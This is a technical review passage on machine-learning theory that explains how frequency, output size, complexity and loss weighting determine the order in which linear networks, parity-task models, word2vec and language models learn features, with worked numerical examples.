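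Broad categories do not always have the advantage. Adults and older children are often quickest to name things at an intermediate level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin". More frequent use of these names may contribute, but intermediate categories are often the easiest to learn even in experiments that control frequency tightly. Saxe and colleagues show that a linear network also learns intermediate categories first if neighbouring categories have opposite properties. For example, eight items could be divided into two kingdoms, with two groups in each kingdom and two items in each group. If a disagreement between two items counts as −1, an item's overlap could be 3 with itself, 2 with the other member of its group, −1 with each item in the other group of its kingdom, and 0 with the other kingdom. The rule for squared singular values then gives (3 + 2 − 1 − 1) − 0 = 3 for the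 kingdoms, (3 + 2) − (−1 − 1) = 7 for the groups and 3 − 2 = 1 for single items, so the network separates the groups within each kingdom before it separates the kingdoms. Learning in order of strength often proceeds from coarse to fine, but it does not have to.

### Unequal frequencies

To study frequency on its own, it helps to remove everything that the items have in common. Suppose each item has a one-hot input, and its output vector y is at right angles to the output vectors of all other items. Each item is then a separate association, and Σyx is the sum over items of p · y · xᵀ, where p is the probability of drawing the item. This sum is already a singular value decomposition. The input direction of each mode is the item itself, the output direction is that of y, and the mode strength is

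s = p · ‖y‖,

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. An item with p = 0.1 and ‖y‖ = 3 has strength 0.3, and one with p = 0.2 and ‖y‖ = 1 has strength 0.2. The network learns the rarer item first. A length of 3 could mean nine yes-or-no properties that no other item has, compared with one such property for the more frequent item.

These inputs are not whitened, since Σxx has the items' different probabilities on its diagonal. The modes still learn independently because all other entries of Σxx are zero. The difference Σyx − W2W1Σxx is what remains to be learned. If the learned map sends each item towards its own y with strength θ, this difference splits into one part for each item, of size p(‖y‖ − θ). No part depends on the strength of another item, so a network that starts without interference between modes never develops any. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues,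 2024) uses the general form of this condition, that the inputs vary along the input directions of the modes.

For separate associations the learning equation becomes

dθ/dt = p · θ(‖y‖ − θ),

and the halfway time is ln(‖y‖/θ0 − 1) / (p‖y‖). Frequency only sets how fast the clock runs for an item: an item that is half as frequent goes through exactly the same curve in twice the time. With θ0 = 0.001, the two items above reach their halfway points at times 26.7 and 34.5. Without a hidden layer, the times are ln 2/p, or 6.9 for the rarer item and 3.5 for the more frequent one, so the order is reversed. The frequency explanation is exactly right for a one-layer network with one-hot inputs.

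A published model of skill learning leads to the same product. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied a network learning several parity tasks, where the correct answer depends on whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 32, is even or odd. Their simplified model already contains the correct function for each task and only has to learn how strongly to use it, with the strength given by two weights multiplied together. Learning on each task then follows an S-shaped curve whose rate is proportional to the task's frequency times the size of its target output. A real network must also discover which bits matter, which slows it down. To account for this delay, Nam and colleagues fitted one constant on a network trained on a single task. With the same constant, the model predicted when a two-layer network would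 learn each of five tasks with different frequencies. They obtained an equivalent result for a transformer. All the tasks had the same target size and were equally difficult, so the experiment tests the effect of frequency but not of size.

The formula predicts a tenfold delay for an item that is ten times rarer, much longer than the twofold delay that Liu, Liu and colleagues measured in *Physics of Skill Learning*. In their experiment, learning the rare task had to wait for the frequent one, but separate associations cannot delay each other in this way.

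Items that share properties also interact when their frequencies differ. Suppose that in the four-item table each animal makes up 40% of the examples and each plant 10%. The mode strengths become about 0.90, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The strongest mode now consists mainly of what the animals share, the second separates the canary from the salmon, and the third consists mainly of what the plants share. The network therefore learns to tell the two animals apart before it learns the general properties of plants. The first and third modes no longer match the directions of Σxx exactly, so they interfere a little, but not enough to change this order.

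### Why the two explanations seem to merge

Suppose the four-item table has g properties shared by all items, c specific to each pair and u specific to each item. The squared singular values are then 4g + 2c + u for the common mode, 2c + u for the split between animals and plants, and u for each of the fine splits. The coefficients 4, 2 and 1 are the numbers of items that have each kind of property.

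This count can be read in terms of frequency or simplicity. In terms of frequency, "can move" is a correct output in half of all training examples and "can fly" in only a quarter, so the network has more opportunities to learn about moving. In terms of simplicity, the division into animals and plants is a single rule that covers several facts, and the network learns this short summary before the details. Both readings describe the same contribution to the same singular value. Showing an item more often also raises the strength of its association, through p. On this view, "frequent first" and "simple first" are compatible, because frequency and sharing both raise the strength of a mode, and strength sets the order of learning.

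The k strongest modes together give the best fit of rank k. A network that adds modes from strongest to weakest therefore appears biased toward the simplest adequate summary at every stage, although nothing in its equations favors low rank.

### Where the contrast survives

The merged account correctly describes how a deep linear network learns, but "simple" has a narrower meaning there than in most discussions of simplicity. Every mode has rank one, so rank cannot explain why the network learns one mode before another. Other measures of simplicity predict the wrong order. The split between animals and plants involves four items and six properties, while the split between canary and salmon involves only two of each. The canary-salmon split is therefore simpler if we count the entries needed to write it down, yet the network learns it later. Sharing predicts the right order because it measures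 how much of the data a pattern covers, which is already close to frequency.

Strength also depends on the choice of encoding. Saxe and colleagues point out that replacing the one-hot inputs with any other set of unit vectors at right angles to each other leaves the timing unchanged, but most other changes to the encoding do affect it. For example, adding the property "brightly coloured", which only the canary and the rose have, changes the strengths to 0.71, 0.43, 0.34 and 0.25. The third mode now separates bright items from dull ones, and the last groups the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose. The salmon's place in the fine categories therefore changes even though its own properties do not.

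How the inputs are coded matters just as much. In the published version of the theory, Saxe and colleagues note that correlations among the inputs can speed up or slow down learning, depending on whether they line up with the distinctions the task requires. Halving the difference between the animal and plant inputs along the direction that separates the two groups lowers the strength of the coarse split from 0.43 to 0.22. This is below the 0.25 of the fine splits, so the learning order reverses even though the items, their properties and their frequencies stay the same.

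Jarvis and colleagues give formulas for this dependence in a family of data sets. In one data set, the inputs contain three yes-or-no features and three copies of an identity label for each of eight items, and the outputs contain one of the features and another identity label. The mode that carries the output feature has strength 1.24, and the weakest modes, which carry only identity, have strength 0.22. If the identity labels use the number 4 instead of 1, the strengths become 4.58 and 3.46. The ratio between them falls from almost 6 to 1.3, although the labels carry the same information and the rank is unchanged.

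*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a linear network whose output layer adapts much faster than its first layer. The growth rate of each mode in this network contains the product of the mode's strength in the inputs and its strength in the targets. In very wide networks with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the paper found that learning depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. A frequency or rank calculated without regard to the code cannot in general predict the order of learning.

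Frequency and output size have separate effects even when their product is the same. An item with p = 0.3 and ‖y‖ = 1 has the same strength as one with p = 0.1 and ‖y‖ = 3. With θ0 = 0.001, the more frequent item reaches its halfway point at 23.0 and the rarer one at 26.7, because the rarer one has further to grow. Learning an association lowers the average squared error by p‖y‖², which is 0.3 for the frequent item and 0.9 for the rarer one. Researchers can also vary frequency and difficulty separately in experiments with nonlinear networks, where an item's difficulty need not be reflected in the length of its output vector.

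### Is the simplicity in the data?

Biderman and colleagues relate their conjecture about frequent patterns to two established findings about simplicity. Networks tend to learn functions that vary slowly with the input before functions that vary quickly, and they learn simple statistics of the data, such as averages, before more complicated ones. Neither finding follows directly from the other, because the first concerns the function a network has learned and the second concerns the distribution of the data. A preference for frequent patterns could explain both if frequent patterns happen to be simple.

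Saxe and colleagues applied the linear theory to items arranged in a ring, such as places around a coast, where neighbours tend to have similar properties. The modes are waves around the ring, and the network learns the slowest waves first. With four items, let the overlap be 1 for an item with itself, 0.4 between neighbours and 0 between opposite items. The squared singular values, up to a common factor, are 1.8 for the mode that is constant around the ring, 1 for the two modes that go up and down once, and 0.2 for the mode that alternates from each item to the next. If neighbours tend to have opposite properties instead, with an overlap of −0.4, these values become 0.2, 1, 1 and 1.8, and the network learns the alternating pattern first. A deep linear network therefore has no built-in preference for slow variation, and learns slow patterns first when they have the largest singular values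 in the data.

This supports the conjecture's claim that simplicity is a property of the data, at least for linear networks. The claim about frequency needs correcting, because learning order depends on frequency multiplied by the size of the output, so an item with p = 0.1 can be learned before one with p = 0.2. Nonlinear networks require a further correction, because a pattern can occur in every training example and still have zero covariance with the output, and showing it more often leaves that covariance at zero.

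## Many tasks that differ in frequency and difficulty

Mode strength combines frequency and output size in one number, but tasks are usually difficult for other reasons. A task may need many features, or the network may first have to discover which inputs matter. Researchers study these cases by mixing artificial tasks whose frequency and difficulty they control. If frequency and difficulty act through one combined quantity, the network should learn a rare task before a frequent one once the rare task is easier by a large enough factor. If difficulty is also a separate cause, it should still have an effect when researchers fix the order of learning.

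### Ranking features by utility

Huang and colleagues trained linear networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks to find out why larger models learn tasks that smaller ones miss. Each input is a vector of 1,024 random numbers, and each task uses its own input directions, at right angles to those of every other task. A shared encoder compresses the input to N numbers, where N is the width of the network, and a separate decoder for each task computes the answer from them. When the network is narrow, encoding one task leaves less room for the others.

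A task's features are the input directions it uses. Feature j contributes an amount λ to the average squared size of the answer, and λ falls as j^(−α). These amounts form the task's spectrum. A task is complex if its spectrum decays slowly, because the network then needs many features to get most of the answer right. Huang and colleagues measure complexity by the number of features needed to cover 90% of the total. In a task with 32 features, α = 3 requires 2 features, α = 2 requires 5, and α = 1.5 requires 12.

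The utility of a feature is

u = π · λ,

where π is the frequency of its task. A missing feature adds λ to the average squared error on its own task, and that task makes up a share π of the data, so the feature adds πλ to the total loss. Because the features are at right angles, these costs simply add up. The best network of width N therefore keeps the N features with the highest utility across all tasks, and its loss is the sum of the utilities of the rest.

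Utility is similar to mode strength but not identical. A feature of size λ changes the answer by √λ per unit of input, so its mode strength is π√λ, just as a separate association has strength p·‖y‖. Suppose one feature has π = 0.2 and λ = 1, and another has π = 0.1 and λ = 3. Their mode strengths are 0.20 and 0.17, but their utilities are 0.2 and 0.3. A wide network that starts from small weights learns the first feature earlier, while a network with room for only one feature ends up with the second. Learning order matches utility if the decoders adapt much faster than the encoder, because each feature then grows at a rate proportional to its utility. Huang and colleagues also expect networks to learn features in order of utility, but their main tests on these networks measure which features remain at the end of training.

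### What happens as the range of complexity widens

When all tasks had the same complexity, the rarer ones needed wider networks, as predicted. In the sharpest test, each of the 32 tasks had a single feature of the same size, so only frequency could affect utility. The k-th most frequent task should then be learned once the width reaches k, and it was, to within the spacing of the 17 widths tested. Training narrow networks for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not help them learn the tasks beyond their capacity.

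Huang and colleagues then varied complexity, first from 4 to 7 features per task and then from 2 to 12. With the wider range, frequency alone no longer predicted the learning order. Networks learned the third feature of the rarest task at a smaller width than the third features of some more frequent tasks. Two tasks illustrate why. One makes up 2% of the data with α = 2.3, and the other makes up 1% with α = 1.5.

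| Feature | Utility in the frequent, simpler task | Utility in the rarer, more complex task |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |
| second | 0.0041 | 0.0035 |
| third | 0.0016 | 0.0019 |

The frequent task is ahead on the first two features but behind on the third because its spectrum decays faster. Ranking by utility accounts for this, and it still predicted the loss on each task in both ranges.

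Huang and colleagues also conclude that a network may learn a frequent task after a rarer one if the frequent task is more complex, which follows from the formula. Suppose a task with α = 1.5 makes up 2% of the data, a task with α = 3 makes up 1%, and each has 32 features. A network of width two keeps the first feature of each, which covers 44% of the frequent task and 83% of the rarer one. It would need a width of seven to cover 80% of the frequent task. Huang and colleagues did not test this arrangement, because the most frequent task in their experiments was always the simplest and the rarest was always the most complex. They observed the reversal only for single features, as in the table.

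These results support one combined quantity for each feature, rather than for each task. Complexity here spreads a task over more features, each of which has to compete for a place, but it doesn't make any single feature harder to learn.

Utility also doesn't account for how the examples are spaced in time. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so its overall frequency stayed the same. Longer gaps weakened learning at every network width, but far more in narrow networks. In those networks, updates for frequent tasks erased most of what the network had learned about the rare task before the next batch.

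### A test on language models

Huang and colleagues also trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with examples of an artificial task. They assigned each of 100 random tokens a hidden value from 0 to 99. In one version of the task, the model had to judge whether the first of two tokens had the smaller value. In the other, it had to add the two values modulo 100. The frequency of the examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

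Larger models learned rarer versions of both tasks and solved examples they had not seen in training. In the runs with the comparison task, the models learned it and two arithmetic tasks from ordinary text in order of frequency. With ten or more examples per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the comparison task once they reached the same loss on ordinary text. With one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off.

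Huang and colleagues varied only frequency in these experiments, because they found the complexity of natural tasks hard to define. The results are therefore equally consistent with an explanation based on utility and one based on frequency alone.

### Parity tasks of equal difficulty

In the regression tasks, a feature is a direction in the input. A parity task is difficult in another way, because the network must find a combination of bits and no single bit has any covariance with the answer. Michaud and colleagues introduced multitask sparse parity, a data set with many such tasks. Part of each input identifies the task, and the rest is a string of random bits. The answer to each task is the parity of its own small set of bits, and task frequencies follow a power law.

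Nam and colleagues used this data set to test their solvable model, in which each skill is a ready-made function. The learned share of a skill at time t follows the S-shaped curve

1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) · e^(−2η·p·B²·S·t)),

where p is the frequency of the task, S the size of its target output, R₀ the starting strength and η the step size. If the function really is ready-made, the constant B² is 1. A trained two-layer network on a single task gave B² = 1/22, so it needed about 22 times as long as the model with the built-in function.

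In the test with five tasks, the frequency of task k was proportional to k^(−1.6), so the fifth task should take about 13 times as long as the first. The network began to learn each task at about the predicted time. In a transformer, with frequencies proportional to k^(−1.9), the starting times grew as k^1.9, in inverse proportion to frequency. Nam and colleagues trained the two-layer network with stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches). The much shorter delay that Liu and colleagues measured for a rare task came from training with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step.

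The constant B² hides the difficulty of discovering a skill. Each of the five tasks depends on three of the same 32 bits, so one value is enough for all of them, but the experiment can't show how frequency combines with difficulty. If some tasks used two bits and others four, each kind would probably need its own constant, which the model provides no way to calculate. Because its skill functions are ready-made, the model also underestimates how many examples learning takes. It can learn a skill from a single example, while Nam and colleagues estimated that the network needed about 800. The network also needed about four hidden neurons for each skill, and because these neurons learned at different speeds, learning a skill fully took longer than predicted.

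### Parity tasks of unequal difficulty

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, varied the number of bits and the predictive value of a pattern separately. In their data, the correct answer is the parity of one group of c bits. The parity of another, usually smaller group of s bits agrees with the answer in a share q of the examples. At the start of training, the signals that draw the weights towards the two groups are

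(q − ½) · g(s) and ½ · g(c),

where g falls steeply with the number of bits. With 51 input bits in total, g is about 15 times smaller for six bits than for four. A four-bit pattern that is right only 60% of the time therefore starts with a signal three times as strong as a six-bit pattern that is always right.

This supports using one combined quantity to describe the start of training. As with p·‖y‖, two properties of the data multiply, so a large enough advantage in one makes up for a disadvantage in the other. But difficulty matters much more here, because the signal shrinks exponentially as the number of bits grows, and only linearly as predictive value falls.

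Learning the easier pattern weakens the signal for the harder one, so the initial signal does not determine the rest of training. Once the network has learned the easier pattern, it answers many examples correctly, which leaves less error to drive further learning. Qiu and colleagues calculate that the signal for the harder pattern shrinks to 4q(1 − q) times its original value, which is 36% for q = 0.9 and 4% for q = 0.99. In their experiments, the delay in learning the harder pattern stayed small until q passed a threshold and then rose steeply. The network eventually learned the harder pattern even at q = 0.99.

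Earlier learning can also make a later task easier. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) adds composite tasks to multitask sparse parity, combining two three-bit tasks into one whose answer is the parity of all six bits. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) propose a general formula in which the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p. Here p is the share of examples that need the skill, and κ is its conditional complexity, or how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. For example, computing x⁸ is much easier for a network that has already learned to square numbers.

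For 64 two-bit parity tasks of equal difficulty, Minniti and colleagues found that more frequent tasks tended to be learned sooner (the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80). They also built pairs of tasks in which the answer to the "child" task depends on the answer to its "parent". When child tasks were only 1.1 times as frequent as their parents, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as frequent, it learned most of the children first. The tasks were the same in both cases, so frequency can outweigh the advantage of learning the parent first.

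A combined quantity predicts this reversal, but the reversal is a weak test of the formula. Minniti and colleagues define κ as the progress a skill still needs divided by how effectively the gradient produces it, so κ/p gives the learning time almost by definition. They did not measure κ independently in the parity experiments. κ also changes whenever the network learns something relevant, so a single fixed score for each task could not predict the whole order.

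### Training the hard feature first

In all these experiments, difficulty affects when or whether a network learns something. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) asked whether difficulty still matters once the network has learned everything. They trained four-layer networks to report two features of 32 input bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four others. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, and eventually reported both perfectly on new inputs.

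Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature only about 5%, even though the network was equally accurate on both. Learning order alone could explain this gap, since the network learned the easy feature first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it, and only then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, so difficulty has an effect beyond that of learning order.

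The rest of the gap is related to the number of ways to represent a hard feature. A network can compute parity through several different intermediate patterns, while all simple ways of representing a single bit are equivalent. When Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant bits, instead of only by their parity, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in networks that had learned both features together. Learning order and the variety of possible representations are two separate causes of the gap. Learning time could still depend on a combined quantity, because the experiment measures how strongly a trained network represents a feature, not how soon the network learns it.

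Frequency had a similar effect on representations. A feature present in 10% of the examples explained less of the variance than an equally difficult feature present in 50%. This comparison changes more than the number of examples, because the variance of a yes-or-no feature also falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.09 at 10%.

The feature that a network learns first is also not always the one it represents most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier to report the colour, texture and shape of objects. Both learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly.

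## Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia

Unlike the task mixtures above, an encyclopedia contains patterns that no researcher chose in advance. Word2vec, one of the simplest language models, is a 2013 algorithm that learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word in a vocabulary. It is so close to a two-layer linear network that word counts are enough to predict its learning order. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) worked out the prediction in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*.

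### From word pairs to a matrix

word2vec trains on pairs of words. A positive pair consists of two words that appear near each other in the text, and a negative pair consists of two words drawn independently. The model's score for a pair, x, is the dot product of the two embeddings. The loss is log(1 + e^(−x)) for a positive pair and log(1 + e^x) for a negative one, so training raises the scores of words that keep company and lowers the scores of random pairs.

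The word2vec model is a linear network with one hidden layer. Multiplying a one-hot input by the first weight matrix gives the word's embedding, and multiplying that embedding by the second gives its scores against every other word. The original algorithm has separate matrices for the two words of a pair, but Karkada and colleagues use a single matrix W for both, so the scores of all pairs are the entries of WWᵀ.

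This case still differs from the solvable one because the loss is not a squared error and some pairs influence training far more than others. Karkada and colleagues replace each logarithm in the loss with its quadratic approximation near x = 0, which for a positive pair is log 2 − x/2 + x²/8. The approximation is accurate only for small scores. At x = 1 it gives 0.318 and the exact value is 0.313, but at x = 3 it still gives 0.318 and the exact value is 0.049. They call it a quartic approximation because each score is quadratic in the weights, so its square is of fourth degree.

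Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that a positive pair consists of words i and j. If positive and negative examples of a pair have the same weight, the score that minimises the approximate loss is

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

The numerator is the deviation from independence, since Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ if words were scattered at random. Suppose "piano" has probability 0.001 and "orchestra" 0.002, so their product is 0.000002. If the two words make up 0.000006 of all positive pairs, three times that product, then M* = 0.000004 / 0.000004 = 1.

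The original loss has a different best score, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ). The two measures are nearly equal for moderate associations but differ greatly for extreme ones.

| Co-occurrence relative to independence | M* | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| never | −2 | −∞ |
| one third | −1 | −1.10 |
| equal | 0 | 0 |
| three times | 1 | 1.10 |
| a hundred times | 1.96 | 4.61 |

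Karkada and colleagues weight the examples so that every pair of vocabulary words counts equally in the loss. Apart from constants, the loss then becomes the sum of (x − M*)² over all pairs. Training has to find a narrow matrix W whose product with its transpose approximates M*, a problem known as matrix factorization. M* takes the place of the input-output covariance matrix, and the derivation requires no assumptions about the statistics of the text. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the weighting may do for language what whitening does for images.

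### When each direction is learned

M* is symmetric, so each of its modes with a positive eigenvalue λ pairs a direction with itself and has strength λ. From small weights, the learned strength follows the same S-shaped curve as in the two-layer linear network. It rises from its starting value s0² to λ in a characteristic time of

τ = (1/λ) · ln(λ/s0²).

If n words all have the same association m with one another, and no association with the rest of the vocabulary, they form a mode of strength λ = n·m. A loose group of 500 words with m = 0.2 therefore has strength 100, and a tight group of 20 words with m = 1 has strength 20. With s0² = 0.001, the groups' characteristic times are 0.12 and 0.50, so the model learns the large, loose group first.

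Karkada and colleagues also derive these curves for random starting weights, in the limit where those weights shrink to zero. As in the two-layer network, early training produces the alignment. They drop terms that become negligible in this limit but have not yet bounded them rigorously.

A d-dimensional embedding has room for d modes, and training fills it with the d strongest. The final embeddings of a small model are therefore the same, up to a rotation, as those of a larger model when it has learned d modes. In this theory, comparing the final embeddings of models of different sizes also shows the order in which a larger model learns its modes.

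### Two billion words

For the main test, Karkada and colleagues took English Wikipedia as of November 2023 and discarded the short articles, leaving 1.58 million articles with 2 billion words. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words as the vocabulary and trained 200-dimensional embeddings with both the approximate model and word2vec with its usual refinements. They computed the theory's curves from the word counts alone.

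The singular values of the approximate model rose one after another, close to the predicted times, with no fitted constants. The prediction assumes vanishing starting weights and infinitely small steps on the whole corpus, but the experiment used word2vec's standard starting weights, which are much larger, and ordinary steps on random batches. The singular values of word2vec itself rose similarly, although its directions mixed somewhat during training.

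The leading directions correspond to topics. The words closest to the first direction are names such as "jones", "scott" and "frank", as expected given Wikipedia's many biographies. The second direction concerns government ("council", "national", "established") and the third geography ("adjacent", "located", "bay"). A direction for warfare comes tenth in the approximate model and eleventh in word2vec. By the hundredth direction, the closest words no longer have an obvious theme.

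Karkada and colleagues also compared the embeddings on three standard tests. One measures how well the model fills in the missing word in analogies, and the other two measure how closely its ranking of word pairs by similarity matches a human ranking. Three of the methods below compute the best 200-dimensional fit to a matrix directly, without gradient descent. "Positive PMI" means PMI with its negative entries set to zero.

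| Method | Analogies correct | MEN (rank correlation) | WordSim353 (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| approximate model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| direct fit to M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| direct fit to positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| direct fit to PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

PMI does badly even though it is the exact optimum of word2vec's loss. A model with unlimited dimensions would eventually reach that optimum, but one with 200 can only approximate it, and a least-squares fit to PMI uses most of its capacity on the very large negative entries for words that almost never appear together. The entries of M* stay between −2 and 2. The leading directions of the approximate model also overlap much more with word2vec's than those of positive PMI do. The similarity tests hardly separate M* from positive PMI, so the evidence favoring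 M* comes from the analogy tests and the overlap in directions.

### Analogies build up over several stages

To complete "man is to woman as king is to ...", the test adds the difference between "woman" and "man" to "king" and finds the nearest word. This works if the difference vectors of many such pairs point roughly the same way. Karkada and colleagues examined these vectors in groups of about 30 pairs and found a strong common direction plus what looked like random noise. The common direction combines a handful of leading modes. For verb forms such as "went" and "going", many of these modes concern history or change over time.

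As the number of learned modes grows, the common direction first becomes easier to distinguish from the noise and then harder, because later modes add more differences between the pairs than agreement. Accuracy on the test often still stays high. More dimensions also spread the vocabulary out, so "tokyo" can remain the nearest word to "japan" plus "paris" minus "france" even when the sum lands further from it. Karkada and colleagues measured this across embedding sizes, relying on the equivalence between size and training time.

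Yang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in a network's alignment during training, and their linear theory suggests a cause. Suppose objects vary in shape and colour. One direction in the network's representation separates red squares from red circles, and another separates blue squares from blue circles. The two directions are the same if the network has learned only the mode for shape. A second mode, which groups red squares with blue circles, makes them differ. If r is the strength of the second mode in the representation divided by that of the first, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is (1 − r)/(1 + r). When the shape mode grows first, the cosine rises towards 1, then falls as the second mode grows relative to it. If r is ⅓ at the end of training, the cosine would end at 0.5.

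### What the weighting does to frequency

At the start of training all scores are near zero, and the pull on a pair's score is proportional to the weighted difference between Pᵢⱼ and PᵢPⱼ. Without weights, this difference is the covariance, with the means subtracted, and frequent words dominate it. If "the" and "of" have probabilities 0.05 and 0.04 and occur together only 10% more often than independence would imply, their difference is 0.0002, and the pull is 50 times as strong as that between "piano" and "orchestra". If the weights are chosen so that every pair counts equally, each pull is proportional to M*, which is about 0.1 for "the" and "of" and 1 for "piano" and "orchestra".

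word2vec's own refinements go much of the way towards equal weights. The algorithm randomly discards most occurrences of very common words. By its formula it would keep 16% of the occurrences of "the" and 18% of those of "of" in this example, and all those of the two rarer words. The pull between "the" and "of" would then be only about 1.5 times as strong as the other one. The algorithm also draws negative examples from a flattened word distribution.

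Karkada and colleagues tested the two simplifications separately on a second corpus of 41 million words. The quartic approximation hardly changed how the singular values grew, but the weighting produced the clean separation between modes. Without the weighting, the theory has no general formula for the learning curves.

The weighting cancels much of the effect of raw frequency, but the model still learns in a definite order. Suppose 100 words occur only in texts on one topic, and independently of one another within those texts. If the topic takes up a tenth of the corpus, any two of the words co-occur ten times as often as they would if they were independent across the whole corpus, so M* is 1.64 and the mode has strength 164. If the topic takes up a hundredth, they co-occur a hundred times as often, so M* is 1.96 and the strength is 196. The rarer topic's mode is slightly stronger, whereas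 in the plain covariance it would be about a ninth as strong.

So the order in which the modes are learned depends on how many words belong to a group and how strongly they co-occur. The usual frequency explanation, that a pattern is learned early because it influences many training examples, does not account for this order. Frequency can still matter indirectly, because a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words probably contains more words from common topics than from rare ones.

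### Which words can follow which contexts

Positive pairs record only that two words appeared near each other, while a modern language model predicts the next word from everything before it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis extend the linear theory to this task using a table with a one where a word ever follows a context and a zero where it never does, centred by subtracting each column's mean. If the vocabulary has four words and two of them can follow a certain context, that context's column is ½, ½, −½, −½. The column is the same even if one of the two words follows nine times out of ten, because the table doesn't record how often each word follows.

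A transformer, the architecture of current language models, computes the representations of all contexts with one set of weights, so a change made for one context affects the others. Zhao and Thrampoulidis instead let training adjust each context's representation freely, so each context works like a one-hot input to a two-layer linear network. With squared loss and small starting weights, their model learns each factor of the centred table at a time inversely proportional to the factor's singular value.

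The assumption makes the problem solvable by removing the transformer. The simplified model therefore cannot use the overlap between contexts that share most of their words. Its word and context embeddings also develop together, whereas He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that hidden states in the Pythia language models encode task information before the output matrix expresses it.

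A small experiment by Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggests that a real transformer learns partly in this order. They trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sentences about organisms for 200 passes through the data. It distinguished animals from plants by pass 20 and learned narrower classes, such as things that live in water, between passes 40 and 200. The broad classes have the larger singular values here, but other accounts of learning order would also predict that they are learned first.

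Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct word. Zhao and Thrampoulidis have simulations for this loss but no proof. In the simulations, the singular values keep growing without limit, and the larger ones still rise first. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, solved the free-embedding model under cross-entropy for a special starting arrangement and for equally frequent classes whose number is a power of two. Even then, the growth of each singular value depends on all the others. In a two-layer model, the growth curves match those for squared loss only while the weights are small.

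The zero-one table could also give the wrong order for the first stages of learning, even if it describes the final geometry correctly. Zhao and Thrampoulidis take it from an analysis of where cross-entropy training ends up, but the start of training depends on how often each word follows each context. A model with near-zero scores gives every word about the same probability, 1/V for a vocabulary of V words. The pull on each score is then the word's actual probability in that context minus 1/V, multiplied by the frequency of the context. A word that follows a context nine times out of ten therefore gets a much stronger pull than one that follows it once in ten.

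### The same fit without the stages

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also give an example in which weights remove the order altogether. Half the classes are common, with R examples each, and half are rare, with one each. The centred table has three distinct singular values: √R for distinctions among common classes, √((R + 1)/2) for the split between common and rare classes, and 1 for distinctions among rare classes. With R = 10, these are 3.16, 2.35 and 1.

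This order appeared in a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, with 100 examples for each of two classes and 10 for each of two others. The network first assigned every image to one common class, then separated the two common classes, and then began to recognise the rare ones. It confused the rare classes with each other until near the end of training.

Weighting each squared error on a common class by 1/R gives every class the same total influence. All the singular values of the weighted table are then 1, and in a simulation of the free-embedding model all the factors grew at the same time. The weights do not change which outputs fit the data perfectly, so a model can reach the same final fit in three stages or without separate stages, depending on how the loss weights the examples.

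In this example, the weighting removes the order entirely, because only class size made the singular values differ. On Wikipedia, an order remains after the weighting, because groups of words differ in how strongly their words co-occur as well as in size.

### Months in a circle

Inside trained language models, the representations of the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, and those of historical years lie along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace these shapes to M* in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. On Wikipedia, the strength of the association between two months depends mainly on the time between them, so March is about as strongly associated with May as August is with October. They call this translation symmetry.

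As with the items on a ring in the linear theory, the modes of such a matrix are waves. Suppose the association decays exponentially with the time between two dates, over a length σ measured in half-years. For closely spaced dates, the strength of the wave with n cycles per year is then proportional to

1 / (1 + π²n²σ²).

With a decay length of three months (σ = 0.5), the yearly waves are about three times as strong as the half-yearly ones. The two strongest directions are a sine and a cosine with one cycle per year, which together trace a circle.

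The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set all associations between months to zero in a matrix for 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle, in the right order, in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and their associations with the months carry the same information. The seasonal modes get stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, so erasing the 12 × 12 entries for pairs of months hardly affects these modes. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to restore the circle, but adding number words was not.

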